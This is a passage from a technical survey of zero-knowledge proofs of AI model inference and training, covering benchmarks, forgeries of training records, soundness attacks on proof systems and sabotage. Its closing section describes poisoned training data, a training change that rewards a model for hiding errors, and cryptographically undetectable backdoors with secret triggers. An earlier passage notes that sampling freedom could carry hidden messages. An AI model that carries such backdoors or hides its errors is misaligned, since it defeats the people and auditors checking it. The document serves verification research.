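| 0.3 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 0.2 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 0.1 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

At the default thresholds, the proved statement remains true even if nearly half of the computation, or nearly half of the generated tokens, is wrong in every reply. Song writes that a provider who cheats at this rate would still be accepted. This seems too pessimistic for large amounts of cheating, at least if every sample has to pass, because by his formula an attempt with 49% of one group wrong would succeed with probability about 2^−102. But with 5% wrong, about one attempt in 220 would succeed, and the provider could make hundreds of attempts in private.

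Song chose the default because common ways of saving money affect most of the computation. Sending a request to a cheaper model makes nearly every block wrong. When he compressed the inputs to all the matrix products, 68% of the blocks went out of range. He also counts a block as wrong if certain blocks it depends on are wrong, which raised the share to 100%.

Some shortcuts stay within the limits. A server can skip earlier tokens that attention would barely use, because leaving them out changes the result by no more than rounding does. In Song's tests on Qwen3-4B, a server that knew exactly which tokens to skip could save 12 to 15% of the computation at 4,000 tokens and 34 to 55% at 16,000 to 32,000. Recording one more value per attention step reduced these savings to 6 to 8% and 19 to 37%. Song also estimates that setting the prompt's internal values to zero partway through the network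 could save about 70% of the work of processing a prompt, while only about 4% of the computation would count as wrong. He excludes this trick from the guarantee as too exotic, and has not measured how badly it would damage the replies.

The check on token choices also allows for rounding error. The proof recomputes the scores from the network's last recorded values and accepts any token that the committed rule could have selected within that error. The random choice depends on a secret key and on fresh numbers from both the customer and the server. The server could try several numbers of its own and choose among the resulting replies, and Song also excludes this from the guarantee. Solberg's seed does not give the server this choice. Any freedom of this kind could also be used to send hidden messages.

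The prototype still takes too much computation to be a lightweight alternative to full proofs. A proof for the small model Qwen3-0.6B took 450 seconds of GPU time, even in a mode with 153 samples and a weaker guarantee. Song reports 1.49 seconds for a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but that test treats the sampled weights as public.

### Requests that get no proof

A missing proof can leak information about a secret model. When an honest provider serves floating-point replies and tries to prove that the integer model would have made the same choices, the proof fails if the two models disagree on any token. Such mismatches would make missing proofs common, and they are most likely where the leading tokens have similar scores. A customer who receives no proof therefore learns something about the hidden scores.

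Song argues that even rare failures let a customer tell secret models apart. Suppose model A fails on one request in 1,000 and model B never fails. Over 3,000 requests, A would fail at least once with probability 95%. A customer who sees no failures can be fairly sure that the model is B, and could use the same test to notice when the provider switches models. The provider couldn't hide a failure by withholding the reply as well as the proof, since the customer would notice the missing reply.

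An early version of Solberg's integer Qwen3-32B went out of range when any of seven rare tokens came first in the prompt. If the model had been secret, anyone who knew of this flaw could have identified the model by sending those tokens. Solberg changed how the model handles such inputs, and afterward found no failures in 3.45 million tokens of real text or in 160 sequences designed to cause them. He warns that someone who knows the weights could still search for an input that causes a failure.

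Song wants an honest service to fail on at most one response in 2^20, or about a million, even if customers design their prompts to cause failures. Failures at this rate would still leak some information, but only to a customer who sends very many requests. With 315 samples per response, meeting the target requires that a single check fail at most about once in 330 million times. Song's tests produced no false alarms in about 3.8 million checks of honest computation, which is too few to confirm that rate. The target therefore depends on the committed error limits being correct for every kernel the provider uses.

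## Benchmarks of proofs of training

A proof of training must cover much more computation than a proof of inference, because training runs the network forward and backward many thousands of times. Published systems have proved the training of small networks and single fine-tuning steps of larger ones. At the speed of Kaizen, a 2024 prover for image-recognition networks, 100,000 training steps would take almost three years to prove. Two proposals from 2026 avoid most of this work. One proves only how the finished model performs on a test, and the other proves only a random sample of the training.

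### What one step has to show

The toy network with weights (3, 5) gives 26 for the input (2, 4). If the training data list 6 as the right answer, the error is 20. The gradient measures how the loss changes with each weight. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is the error times the input, or 20 · (2, 4) = (40, 80). With a learning rate of 1/40, the optimizer subtracts (1, 2) from the weights. The new weights (2, 3) give 16, which halves the error to 10.

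A proof of this step has to show that:

- the input (2, 4) and the answer 6 are in the committed dataset, at the place that the declared schedule assigns to this step;
- the old weights give 26, and the gradient is (40, 80);
- the optimizer turns (3, 5) into (2, 3).

The prover commits to both the old and the new weights. The public statement is that one declared training step turns the old committed weights into the new ones. The weights, data and gradient can all stay secret.

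The backward pass works layer by layer from the output to the input. If a layer computes Z = AW from its input A and weights W, and G is the gradient for Z, the backward pass computes AᵀG, the gradient for W, and GWᵀ, the gradient for A, which the previous layer uses. Each matrix product in the forward pass therefore leads to two more in the backward pass, and sumcheck can prove all three.

Activation functions need separate treatment in both the forward and backward passes. In the backward pass, ReLU keeps the gradient where the input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) proves both passes of ReLU at once by splitting each input z into bits. If the sign bit s is 1 for negative numbers and 0 otherwise, the output is (1 − s)z and the gradient g becomes (1 − s)g. The proof shows that every bit is 0 or 1 and that the bits represent z, so the prover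 can't use a different sign in each pass.

Adam, a common optimizer, adds square roots and divisions to the computation being proved. It also keeps running averages of past gradients, which the prover must commit to along with the weights. A trainer who could choose the batches freely could skip part of the committed data or repeat a few examples thousands of times. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) therefore requires every batch and every random choice to follow from a committed seed.

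### Joining the steps

If each training step has its own proof, the verifier has to check 100,000 proofs for a run of 100,000 steps. Recursion can merge them in pairs until one is left, as it does in some proofs of inference. Suppose one proof shows that a step leads from commitment C₀ to C₁, and another shows that a step leads from C₁ to C₂. The merged proof shows that both proofs are valid and that the first step ends where the second begins, so two steps lead from C₀ to C₂. Merging the proofs for 1,024 steps takes ten rounds. The final proof is short, but the prover still has to prove every step, and the merging adds to its work.

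*SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) uses recursion for recurrent networks, which process a text one character at a time and keep a summary of the earlier characters. The network uses the same weights at every character, so the proof has to show that the gradient sums the contributions from every character. For a network with 12 million parameters, SUMMER takes 70.1 seconds to prove each training step. The final proof is 165 kilobytes and takes 20 milliseconds to check, however many training steps it covers.

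zkDL does without recursion. Once the prover has committed to the weights, gradients and ReLU bits of every step, the equations for step 500 can be proved without first proving step 499. Sun and colleagues stack matrix products of the same size from all layers and steps, and prove the whole stack with one sumcheck. Stacking 1,024 products adds only ten rounds. However, the size of the commitments and the time to check them grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the prover has to keep all the committed values until it makes the proof.

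### Measured proving times

The first practical system, by Garg and colleagues (2023), covers logistic regression, a classifier that turns one weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. According to a comparison by Liang and colleagues, the system spends about an hour committing and then 10 minutes proving the training of a model with about 1,000 parameters. The proof is 350 MB.

zkDL, also from 2023, takes less than a second per step for an eight-layer network with just over 10 million parameters. Each step trains on 64 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Kaizen takes 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, per step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network of nearly the same size. ZKAudit (2024) takes 328 seconds for the smaller image network MobileNet v2.

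VeriLoRA (2026) covers the largest model in this group, OPT-13B, which has 13 billion parameters. It proves LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 5,120 × 5,120 matrix, which has 26 million weights, the correction might be the product of a 5,120 × 8 and an 8 × 5,120 matrix, which together contain about 82,000 numbers. The backward pass must still send gradients through the frozen layers, but it doesn't need to compute gradients for their weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that VeriLoRA takes about 250 seconds on an A100 to prove one fine-tuning step of OPT-13B.

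| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | 100,000 steps at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 min for the run | – |
| zkDL | eight-layer network | 10 million | under 1 s per step | under 28 hours |
| Kaizen | VGG-11 | 10.1 million | 882 s per step | 2.8 years |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2 | 3.5 million | 328 s per step | 1 year |
| SUMMER | recurrent network | 12 million | 70.1 s per step | 81 days |
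| VeriLoRA | OPT-13B, correction only | 13 billion | 250 s per step | 289 days |

With Kaizen, proving 100,000 training steps one after another at 15 minutes each would take about 1,040 days. A trainer who keeps the weights from every step could prove many steps in parallel, and 1,000 machines might finish in little more than a day, though the total amount of computing would be the same.

zkDL's step is roughly 900 times faster than Kaizen's, but the two times cover different work. VGG-11 is a convolutional network and uses each weight many times per image, so its number of parameters says little about the number of multiplications to prove. Kaizen also joins the steps by recursion. Its final proof is 1.63 MB and takes 130 milliseconds to check, even after a long run. zkDL's time covers the arithmetic of a training step in a network with ReLU, and leaves the verifier with more to check as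 the run gets longer. Some of the gap may also come from hardware, since zkDL's prover runs on a GPU.

None of these systems covers the reinforcement learning that developers now use to finish training their language models, in which the model trains on its own answers. A second network, the reward model, often scores those answers. A proof of one training step would have to cover the answers and scores as well as the update. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) proves only the scores, which takes 50 to 206 seconds for reward models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

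### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, which uses no zero-knowledge proofs and requires much less computation. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. A verifier who has the data loads one saved checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and compares the result with the trainer's. To save time, the verifier repeats only some of the intervals, preferably those where the weights changed most. It also has to accept small differences, because GPUs don't always round in the same way.

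The scheme assumed that forging a record would take at least as much work as training the model. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2022 that this was wrong. In their attack, someone who has the final weights but didn't train them invents a series of checkpoints, each close to the one before, that lead from random weights to the final ones. The attacker then makes tiny changes to the training examples so that training from any of these checkpoints barely moves the weights. The verifier's result is therefore within the accepted difference from the next invented checkpoint. In 2023, Fang and colleagues found forgeries that took less computation and worked against more versions of the check. They argued that nobody can prove such records secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn.

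An exact proof of training tolerates no discrepancies that a trainer could exploit, but the trainer still chooses the initial weights. Someone with a copied model could start from its weights, declare a learning rate close to zero, and produce a valid proof of a training run that barely changes them. To rule this out, a verifier must check the declared training procedure and have evidence that the initial weights were random, such as a published seed that generates them.

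### Testing the committed model

Liang and colleagues call zkLLMPoT a proof of training, but it leaves out the training process. It proves how well the finished model does on texts that an auditor chooses after the company has committed to the weights:

1. The auditor chooses a measure and a range of acceptable results.
2. The company commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test texts and sends them to the company.
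4. The company runs the model on them, states the result and proves it in zero knowledge.

A company that knew the texts before step 2 could train on them, as it can with any public benchmark. Once it has committed to the weights, it can't change them to suit the test. This protection works only once per set of texts, so the auditor needs new texts for the next model.

The standard measure is the loss on the next token, which is low if the model gave the actual token a high probability. Other measures use almost the same proof. The auditor can compare losses on texts about two groups of people, or test whether the model refuses harmful requests. An unusually low loss on a particular text suggests that the model memorized it.

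Liang and colleagues cite earlier experiments to show how large the effects of training can be. Further training on biomedical papers reduced a model's loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 27% to 37%. A company that claims to have trained a medical model could prove an improvement of this kind, but the auditor would need enough text to measure it. If losses vary from token to token with a standard deviation of 2, the average over 512 tokens has a standard error of about 0.09, or more if neighboring tokens tend to have similar losses.

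Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds for 512 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model, but they calculated this from separate benchmarks and did not report a proof of the complete model. They timed the main operations on artificial data of the right dimensions, estimated some of the non-linear ones from measurements at other sizes, multiplied each time by how often the model uses that operation, and added the results. The total excludes the one-time commitment to the weights, which takes 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for this model.

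The proof contains one forward pass and no training steps, so the proving time doesn't depend on how long the training took. It also can't show which data the company used, how much computing it did, or whether it trained the model at all. A company that had copied a rival's weights could pass the audit with the rival's score. zkLLMPoT is therefore useful for enforcing rules about what a model can do, but of little use for enforcing rules about how companies may train one.

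### Sampling a frontier training run

Rules of the second kind already exist. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and regulators rely on companies to report the number. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to replace these reports with proofs, for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, while adding less than 10% to the cost of training. They cite an earlier estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000. Their design avoids this by proving only randomly chosen parts of the run:

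1. Before training, the company publishes a hash that covers the dataset, the initial weights and a precise specification of one training step. The specification, including the model's architecture, stays secret.
2. The company makes its GPUs add numbers in a fixed order, so that a repeated step gives exactly the same result.
3. At every step, the GPUs hash the input and output of each layer and four sets of numbers from its attention. The company publishes the hashes in a chain.
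4. Devices that belong to the auditor sit on the network cables between the servers and hash the traffic. Without this outside record, the company could invent consistent hashes for a run that never took place.
5. The auditor signs the end of the chain and then reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed decides which steps, layers and numbers the company has to prove.
6. The company repeats the chosen steps and proves that the chosen numbers match the published hashes and follow from the specification.

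The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs used, so the company doesn't have to train an integer model. However, Freivalds' test and ordinary sumcheck don't work here, because they add numbers in a different order and would reject correct results. The prover instead recomputes individual entries of each matrix product, one multiplication and one addition at a time.

For one step of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters, the paper's figures imply that doing this for every entry would take 1,024 GPUs about 170 years. Sampling 4,605 random entries per product for most of the matrix products, and fewer for attention, reduces the estimate to seven hours, at a cost of about $14,000. If 1% of the entries in a product are wrong, the probability that the sample misses them all is 0.99^4,605, or about 10⁻²⁰. If only 0.01% are wrong, that probability is 63%.

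The auditor also samples the steps. If 1% of them are wrong throughout, 1,000 random checks have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of missing them all. But if only one step out of 100,000 is wrong, 1,000 checks find it only 1% of the time, as Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge. One wrong step may be enough for a dishonest company, which could train better weights in secret, swap them in at that step, and follow the declared procedure before and after. To rule this out, the company would have to prove every step, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name as a possible later version with drawbacks of its own.

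Their estimate of the total overhead is 2 to 10%, for a training run that costs $100 million:

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of addition | 1.6–8.2% | measured on a 7-billion-parameter model |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | estimate |
| Storing recent weights | under 0.1% | estimate |
| Making the proofs | 0.33% | estimate |

The estimate for the proofs assumes 10,610 checks. Most cover a single operation, and only ten cover a whole step.

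#### What they ran

The experiments tested the GPUs and the network rather than the proofs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues trained Llama 7B on eight H100s with and without a fixed order of addition. Fixing the order slowed training by 1.6% with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Longer texts would presumably slow it further, because most of the delay comes from the backward pass of attention.

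They also tested how GPUs combine their results. One common method, in which the GPUs inside a server split up each matrix product, gave varying results for large messages. The settings that fixed this reduced bandwidth by 64 to 89%. The overhead estimate leaves out this loss, which they hope to avoid with custom software. A preliminary hashing program slowed training by 1.6 to 3.3%, and they expect a better one to achieve the lower figure in the table.

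They report no proof of any training step. The riskiest of their 13 open problems, they say, is a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a language model with at least a million parameters, because failure would mean redesigning the protocol. zkDL had already proved backward passes for a larger network, but in integer arithmetic. The open problem is to prove them in floating-point arithmetic and match the GPU's results bit for bit.

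#### What has to hold

The estimate assumes that a GPU rounds after every addition in the standard way, but some chips, such as the A100, don't. The proof needs a separate set of equations for each type of chip, which may require more or fewer than the assumed 90 equations per multiplication and addition. The assumed speed of the prover, a million equations per second on each GPU, is also untested for this kind of arithmetic.

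The network devices can't observe traffic between GPUs inside one server. Nobody has yet built an open, verified device that is fast enough, or worked out a standard way to match the bytes on a cable with the numbers in the model. The security argument also assumes that the devices keep their keys secret from the auditor and don't collude with the company.

Storing the weights of a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 810 GB per step, so the last 100 steps take 81 terabytes, which a large cluster can easily hold. Storing all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. A company that deletes old weights must either be able to recompute them exactly or let the auditor sample each stretch of training before it deletes the data.

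Even an honest company would sometimes fail a check, because faulty chips occasionally flip a bit without anyone noticing. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect between 100 and 1,000 such errors in a run of this size. If an auditor excuses them, a dishonest company could pass off deliberate changes as chip errors.

The design also covers only the first, longest phase of training, in a single data centre, for models that use all their weights for every token. It would need extensions to cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several sites. The estimate of 36 months to a working prototype depends on progress with the open problems, but not on new chips.

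#### Counting operations

The design is most convincing as a check on how much computation training uses. The specification fixes the number of operations per step, and each proof adds that number to a running total and compares the total with a declared limit. For example, at 10²⁰ operations per step, a limit of 10²⁵ allows 100,000 steps.

Hiding extra work inside the declared run would leave traces. A larger model would not fit the committed dimensions, and extra steps would add network traffic. If the company secretly used twice the declared data, half the steps would contain examples that aren't in the committed dataset. Checking seven random steps would catch this with probability 1 − (1/2)⁷, or 99.2%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000.

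### Undeclared runs

All these proofs begin with a commitment that the company chooses to publish. If the company trains another model in a data centre that the regulator doesn't know about, the regulator has no commitments to test and no devices on the cables there, and every proof from the declared run remains valid. The secret site need not be enormous. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 4,096 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 71 days.

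The company could also use the results of a secret run in a declared one. It could start the declared run from the secretly trained weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave proof of where the initial weights came from to future work. Or it could have the secret model write part of the training data. In both cases the declared run would match the company's description, but its operation count would leave out most of the computing behind the final model. Poisoned training data would pass the same checks.

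Arms-control treaties face the same difficulty and don't rely on declarations alone. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point to nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material, visit sites and, under rules added in 1997, take environmental samples. The Chemical Weapons Convention has routine inspections of declared sites and a procedure for challenging a country about undeclared ones, which no country has used. A regulator of AI training could similarly keep accounts of chips. If a company owned 20,000 chips and its proved runs accounted for the work of 16,000, the regulator would know to ask about the other 4,000. It would first need a reliable record of who had bought the chips and where they were.

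## Attacks and audits that found false proofs accepted

A soundness theorem for a protocol does not guarantee that the program a customer relies on is sound. Many known failures come from programs that leave out a check the theorem depends on. In 2025, cryptographers also showed that two common assumptions behind such theorems can fail.

### Missing constraints

Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities in systems that use SNARKs, the family of short proofs that includes zk-SNARKs. The vulnerabilities came from 107 audit reports, 16 public disclosures and the bug trackers of popular projects, covering nearly six years up to 2024. The collection can't show how common such flaws are, because it contains only those that somebody found and published. It is also older than most provers for language models.

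Chaliasos and colleagues consider missing constraints one of the most pressing problems. A constraint is an equation or range limit that the proof enforces. Developers must write both the instructions that compute each value and the constraints that the values must satisfy. A dishonest prover can ignore the instructions and use any values that satisfy the constraints.

An example program in the paper multiplies a public number by the square root of a secret number X. The prover supplies the root, and a constraint requires its square to equal X. Without this constraint, the prover could use any number as the root. Even with it, X can have two roots. Modulo 17, both 2 and 15 square to 4, so if X is 4 and the public number is 3, the program accepts both 6 and 11. A developer who wants only the smaller root has to limit the root's range.

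Ordinary tests tend to miss this kind of flaw because an honest prover computes the right root even when no constraint requires it to, so its proofs pass. To find the flaw, a tester has to write a prover that cheats.

Solberg did this for Sable, and one of his tests shows how a single missing range limit can distort a neural network's results. In the normalization step it targets, a sum of 130,050, multiplied by 2^14, wraps around to a valid table entry. The program should divide this sum by 2^2, so the dishonest scale is wrong by a factor of 2^16. The next matrix product scales its results by the square root of the chosen factor, so by Solberg's formulas they would be 2^8, or 256, times too large, or capped at the format's maximum of 127. Solberg forged a proof with a wrapped multiplication of this kind. His verifier rejected it, but accepted the same proof after he removed the range limit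 from the prover and verifier.

Another of his forgeries changed every token that a small test model generated. To show that it has picked the right scale for a row, the prover compares a sum with a limit, and the most direct form of this comparison multiplies the sum by 4. The sum can reach 2^29, so the product can reach 2^31, which is slightly more than p. A false comparison can then wrap around and pass. Solberg divides the whole comparison by 4 to prevent this.

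A missing constraint can also let a prover fake the result of a step that selects one number from a row. The prover supplies the number's position in binary, and the constraints must force each digit to be 0 or 1. For the row (3, 5), the selected number is 3 + 2b, where b is the digit. Without that constraint, the prover can set b to 4 and get 11, which isn't in the row.

Solberg's tests also corrupt each message of a proof in turn, use the wrong weights, and choose tokens that don't follow from the seed. The verifier rejected all of these. However, Solberg ran the tests on small models and designed the attacks himself, so the results are weak evidence about mistakes he didn't think of.

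Chaliasos and colleagues point out that some applications save computation by doing range checks in ordinary code instead of in the proof. Sable checks its weights this way, so a verifier who accepts a secret model without evidence that its weights are in range is relying on a theorem that may not apply.

### Bugs in the program being proved

A proof system can work correctly and still prove something other than what was intended. Zero-knowledge virtual machines are proof systems that can prove the execution of any ordinary program. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a program that adds two secret 32-bit numbers and publishes the sum. If the published sum is 5, the inputs may have been 2 and 3, or 6 and 4,294,967,295, because 32-bit addition wraps around. The proof is valid in both cases, so it doesn't show that both numbers were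 small.

zkSecurity notes that it may be impossible to work out what went wrong after such a bug, because the public record of a proof consists of commitments and a few opened values, which usually look like random numbers. One of its researchers therefore has AI agents write programs directly in a processor's instructions and prove them correct before anyone uses them.

For a proof of inference, the equivalent bug would be an error in F, the public description of the computation, such as a missing stopping rule.

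### Attacks on the Fiat–Shamir transform

The Fiat–Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's challenges with hashes, can fail if the hash leaves out part of the statement. Suppose a program's two outputs are 6 and 8, and the polynomial through them is 6 + 2x. A sumcheck-based proof starts by evaluating the polynomial through the claimed outputs at a random point. If the hash gives x = 4, the correct polynomial equals 14. If the hash leaves out the claimed outputs, a prover can compute the challenge first and then claim outputs of 2 and 5, because their polynomial, 2 + 3x, also equals 14 at x = 4.

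Frozen Heart is a family of real vulnerabilities of this type. Chaliasos and colleagues attribute it to incomplete descriptions in the papers that introduced the proof systems. A programmer could therefore follow the published description closely and still write a verifier that accepts forged proofs.

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack that doesn't need a programming mistake. It works on a standard proof system based on GKR, a protocol that checks a circuit's output by working backward through its layers. For any hash function the system might use, an attacker can construct a circuit and an accepted proof of a false statement about that circuit.

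The attack uses a circuit that computes the hash itself. In the simplest case, the first challenge depends on the committed input and the claimed output. If the circuit can compute the challenge from its input, it can produce an output that differs from the claimed one but agrees with it at the challenge point. Suppose the prover claims that both outputs are 0, the arithmetic is modulo 17, and the circuit computes a challenge of 4. The circuit then outputs 13 and 14. The polynomial through these values is 13 + x, which equals 17, or 0 modulo 17, at x = 4. The false claim passes this test, and the prover can follow the rest of the protocol honestly because the remaining claim is true.

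Khovratovich and colleagues extend the attack to circuits that look harmless. Given any circuit and any desired output, they can build a second circuit that computes the same function, then produce an accepted proof of the false claim that the second circuit gave the desired output. Comparing the two circuits' results would not reveal the attack, so a security guarantee has to depend on how the circuit is built.

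#### How much this matters

The usual soundness theorems assume that the hash behaves like a truly random function. Cryptographers already knew that relying on this assumption could go wrong. *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm, Revisited* showed that for many well-studied proofs, a common type of security argument can't derive the Fiat-Shamir transform's soundness from any standard, testable assumption. But the earlier protocols that actually failed had been designed to fail, whereas people use the GKR-based system. Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025) argues that idealized models can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure in practice.

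Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* describes the result as exciting in theory but still highly contrived, and unlikely to lead to practical attacks.

For proofs of inference, the main question is who chooses the circuit, because the attacker supplies it in every version of the attack. In the main version, the attacker chooses the circuit after learning which hash function the system uses. Khovratovich and colleagues also describe versions in which the circuit doesn't depend on the hash function, but these need either a very deep circuit or further assumptions about the cryptography.

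A company that proves a well-known open model doesn't have this freedom. In Solberg's design, a public registry fixes the circuit in advance, and anyone can see that it consists of matrix products, rounding steps and table lookups. The circuit doesn't compute the Fiat–Shamir hash, or the hashes that select random tokens, which the verifier computes directly.

Sable has a second advantage over the system that Khovratovich and colleagues attacked. Basic GKR commits only to the circuit's input, so later values can depend on the hash of that input. Sable also commits to most intermediate values before it draws the first challenge. A circuit built to predict the challenge would have to include its prediction in the hashed data, which would change the challenge. The published attack wouldn't work on Sable without major changes, though this doesn't prove that no such attack exists.

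Song proposes hidden architectures, which would remove the protection of a public circuit. He assumes that the provider may choose a malicious configuration. Outsiders couldn't inspect the circuit, so the protocol itself would have to provide the security.

Recursion also gives more reason to suspect the circuit, because the new circuit has to include the verifier's hash computations, which the attack needs. Including them isn't a flaw, since the complete circuit would still be fixed and public, but someone would have to check that it uses the hash only to verify the earlier proof.

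The simplest remedy is to accept only a fixed set of circuits that people have inspected in advance. A system that has to accept circuits from strangers could use a hash that requires more sequential steps than any circuit the system will prove, so that no circuit can compute the challenge. This doesn't work well with recursion, which requires a circuit large enough to compute the hash.

### Disproved conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes

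Hash-based proofs such as Sable's and FlashProve's encode data with a Reed–Solomon code and check the encoding at random positions. Checking fewer positions makes the proof much smaller, and some systems have done this by relying on conjectures that nobody had proved.

Before the check, the prover uses random coefficients to merge many encoded lists into one. If a claim about the original data is false, the merged list should differ from every encoding that would support the claim. The more positions differ, the more likely a random check is to catch the false claim. In Sable, the encoded data are twice as long as the original. For such a code, known theorems guarantee differences in about 28% of positions, apart from a negligible chance that the merging hides the problem. Sable therefore puts a limit of 0.72 on the chance that one random check misses a false claim.

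The conjectures would raise the guaranteed share to nearly 50%, so each check would miss only about half the time. Sable could then reach the same security with 74 positions instead of 153. This would cut the part of the proof that reveals encoded values by about half, a tempting reduction when a proof takes 135 MiB.

In 2025, Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved the strongest forms of these conjectures, in which the guarantee holds up to the theoretical limit. Their result alone doesn't let anyone forge a proof, and somewhat weaker conjectures could still be true. But if designers chose a system's number of checks based on the disproved versions, they no longer have a valid argument for its stated security level.

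Solberg's bound doesn't depend on these conjectures, because he uses only proven limits on this kind of error, though he combines them with an argument of his own. Avoiding the conjectures makes his proofs larger. Parts of Song's system rely on even weaker assumptions. The one-time proof that accompanies his model commitment doesn't need any assumption about how errors behave when lists are merged.

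### What computer-checked proofs cover

Long security arguments can contain mistakes that readers miss. FlashProve uses Lean for its theorems on completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a mathematical proof and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

The theorems cover FlashProve's slow verifier, which is written in Lean, but not the fast C++ verifier meant for everyday use. Help Net Security reports that the two agreed on every test proof. This makes a large difference between them less likely, but the C++ verifier could still accept a type of false proof that wasn't among the tests. In an important dispute, an auditor could avoid this risk by running the slow verifier too.

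The developers also don't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper's claims, and the developers provide an interactive viewer to help.

Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* shows how such a comparison can go wrong. Succinct, which develops proof systems, had designed VEIL, a method that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs and increases the prover's work by about 3%. Its security depended on about 30 pages of arguments that nobody outside the company had reviewed. Dalal's team used Anthropic's Claude models to write the theorems and proofs in Lean, which took one to two times as much human work as writing the paper.

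The process exposed an error in the paper's claim that one protocol was perfectly zero-knowledge, meaning that a simulator's imitation proofs follow exactly the same probabilities as real ones. The protocol was only statistically zero-knowledge against an honest verifier, so the probabilities could differ by a tiny amount. Dalal says this makes no difference in practice, because Succinct applies the Fiat–Shamir transform afterward.

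The more worrying errors were in the definitions, which Lean can't check against what their writers meant. Claude sometimes reversed the order of "for every" and "there exists", which can change a claim's meaning. For example, "every lock has a key" doesn't mean that one key opens every lock. Claude also defined dishonest provers that lacked some of the information a real attacker would have. Lean would accept a correct proof that such a prover fails, even though a real attacker might succeed. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions themselves and use the AI only for the proofs.

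A Lean proof can also depend on axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation reviewed the Lean proofs for SP1, Succinct's zero-knowledge virtual machine, and found four explicit axioms. If one axiom contradicted the others, Lean could prove anything, including that an insecure system is secure. Song reports that his 28 Lean files use only the standard axioms and contain no placeholders for missing proofs. The files don't cover his whole system, but he labels each claim in his paper as checked by Lean, proved on paper, measured, assumed, or open.

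The remaining gap is between the Lean protocol and the code that people run. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a way to narrow it. The pipeline translates existing cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, and AI systems then search for proofs that the translated code meets its specification. The AI systems can't introduce a false proof, because Lean's kernel checks their work. But a mistake in the specification would still go unnoticed, and the translation has to preserve what the original code does. The method could suit Song's verifier, which is written in Rust. FlashProve's fast verifier is in C++ and much of Sable's is in Python, so their developers would need to find other translation tools or rewrite the code.

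## Impossibility results and poisoning experiments on sabotage

Proofs can detect sabotage only if it makes a reply or a training run differ from what the company declared, so they can't detect poisoned data in a dataset the company has committed to, or other sabotage that is part of the declaration. Cryptographers have proved that some sabotage of a training run would also escape every practical test of the finished model. Experiments show that the effects of poisoned data can survive later training.

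### Before and after the commitment

After a company publishes the commitment C_W, a proof of inference can expose a substituted model, an edited reply or altered weights, but only if the company has to produce a proof for that particular reply and someone checks it.

Altered weights may not change every reply. Suppose an intruder replaces the toy weights (3, 5) with (3, 6) on the server that answers customers, while a separate machine makes the proofs from the correct weights. For the input (2, 4), the server replies 30 instead of 26, so the proof fails. For the input (2, 0), both sets of weights give 6, so the proof passes. An intruder could alter a language model so that it misbehaves only on rare inputs, and only the proofs for its replies to those inputs would fail.

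Sabotage before the commitment is harder to catch:

| Sabotage | Proof of inference | Proof of training |
|---|---|---|
| Edited reply or substituted model | fails | not relevant |
| Weights altered after the commitment | fails if the reply changes | not relevant |
| Weights altered between training and the commitment | passes | fails |
| Tampered random numbers in training | passes | passes unless it covers their source |
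| Poisoned training data | passes | passes |
| Flawed training procedure | passes | passes |

The last column assumes that the company proves every training step, since a random sample of steps could miss a single change. A flawed procedure still passes if the company declared it. For example, a disloyal employee might change the training code so that it rewards a model for hiding errors. If the company then commits to that code, the proof will confirm that the company ran it correctly.

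### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. The company could sell this service to applicants.

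They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. They prove this for two situations, which differ in what the tester can see:

| | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| Tester sees | the model's answers to any inputs | weights, training data and random numbers |
| Models covered | any classifier | two types of network with one hidden layer |
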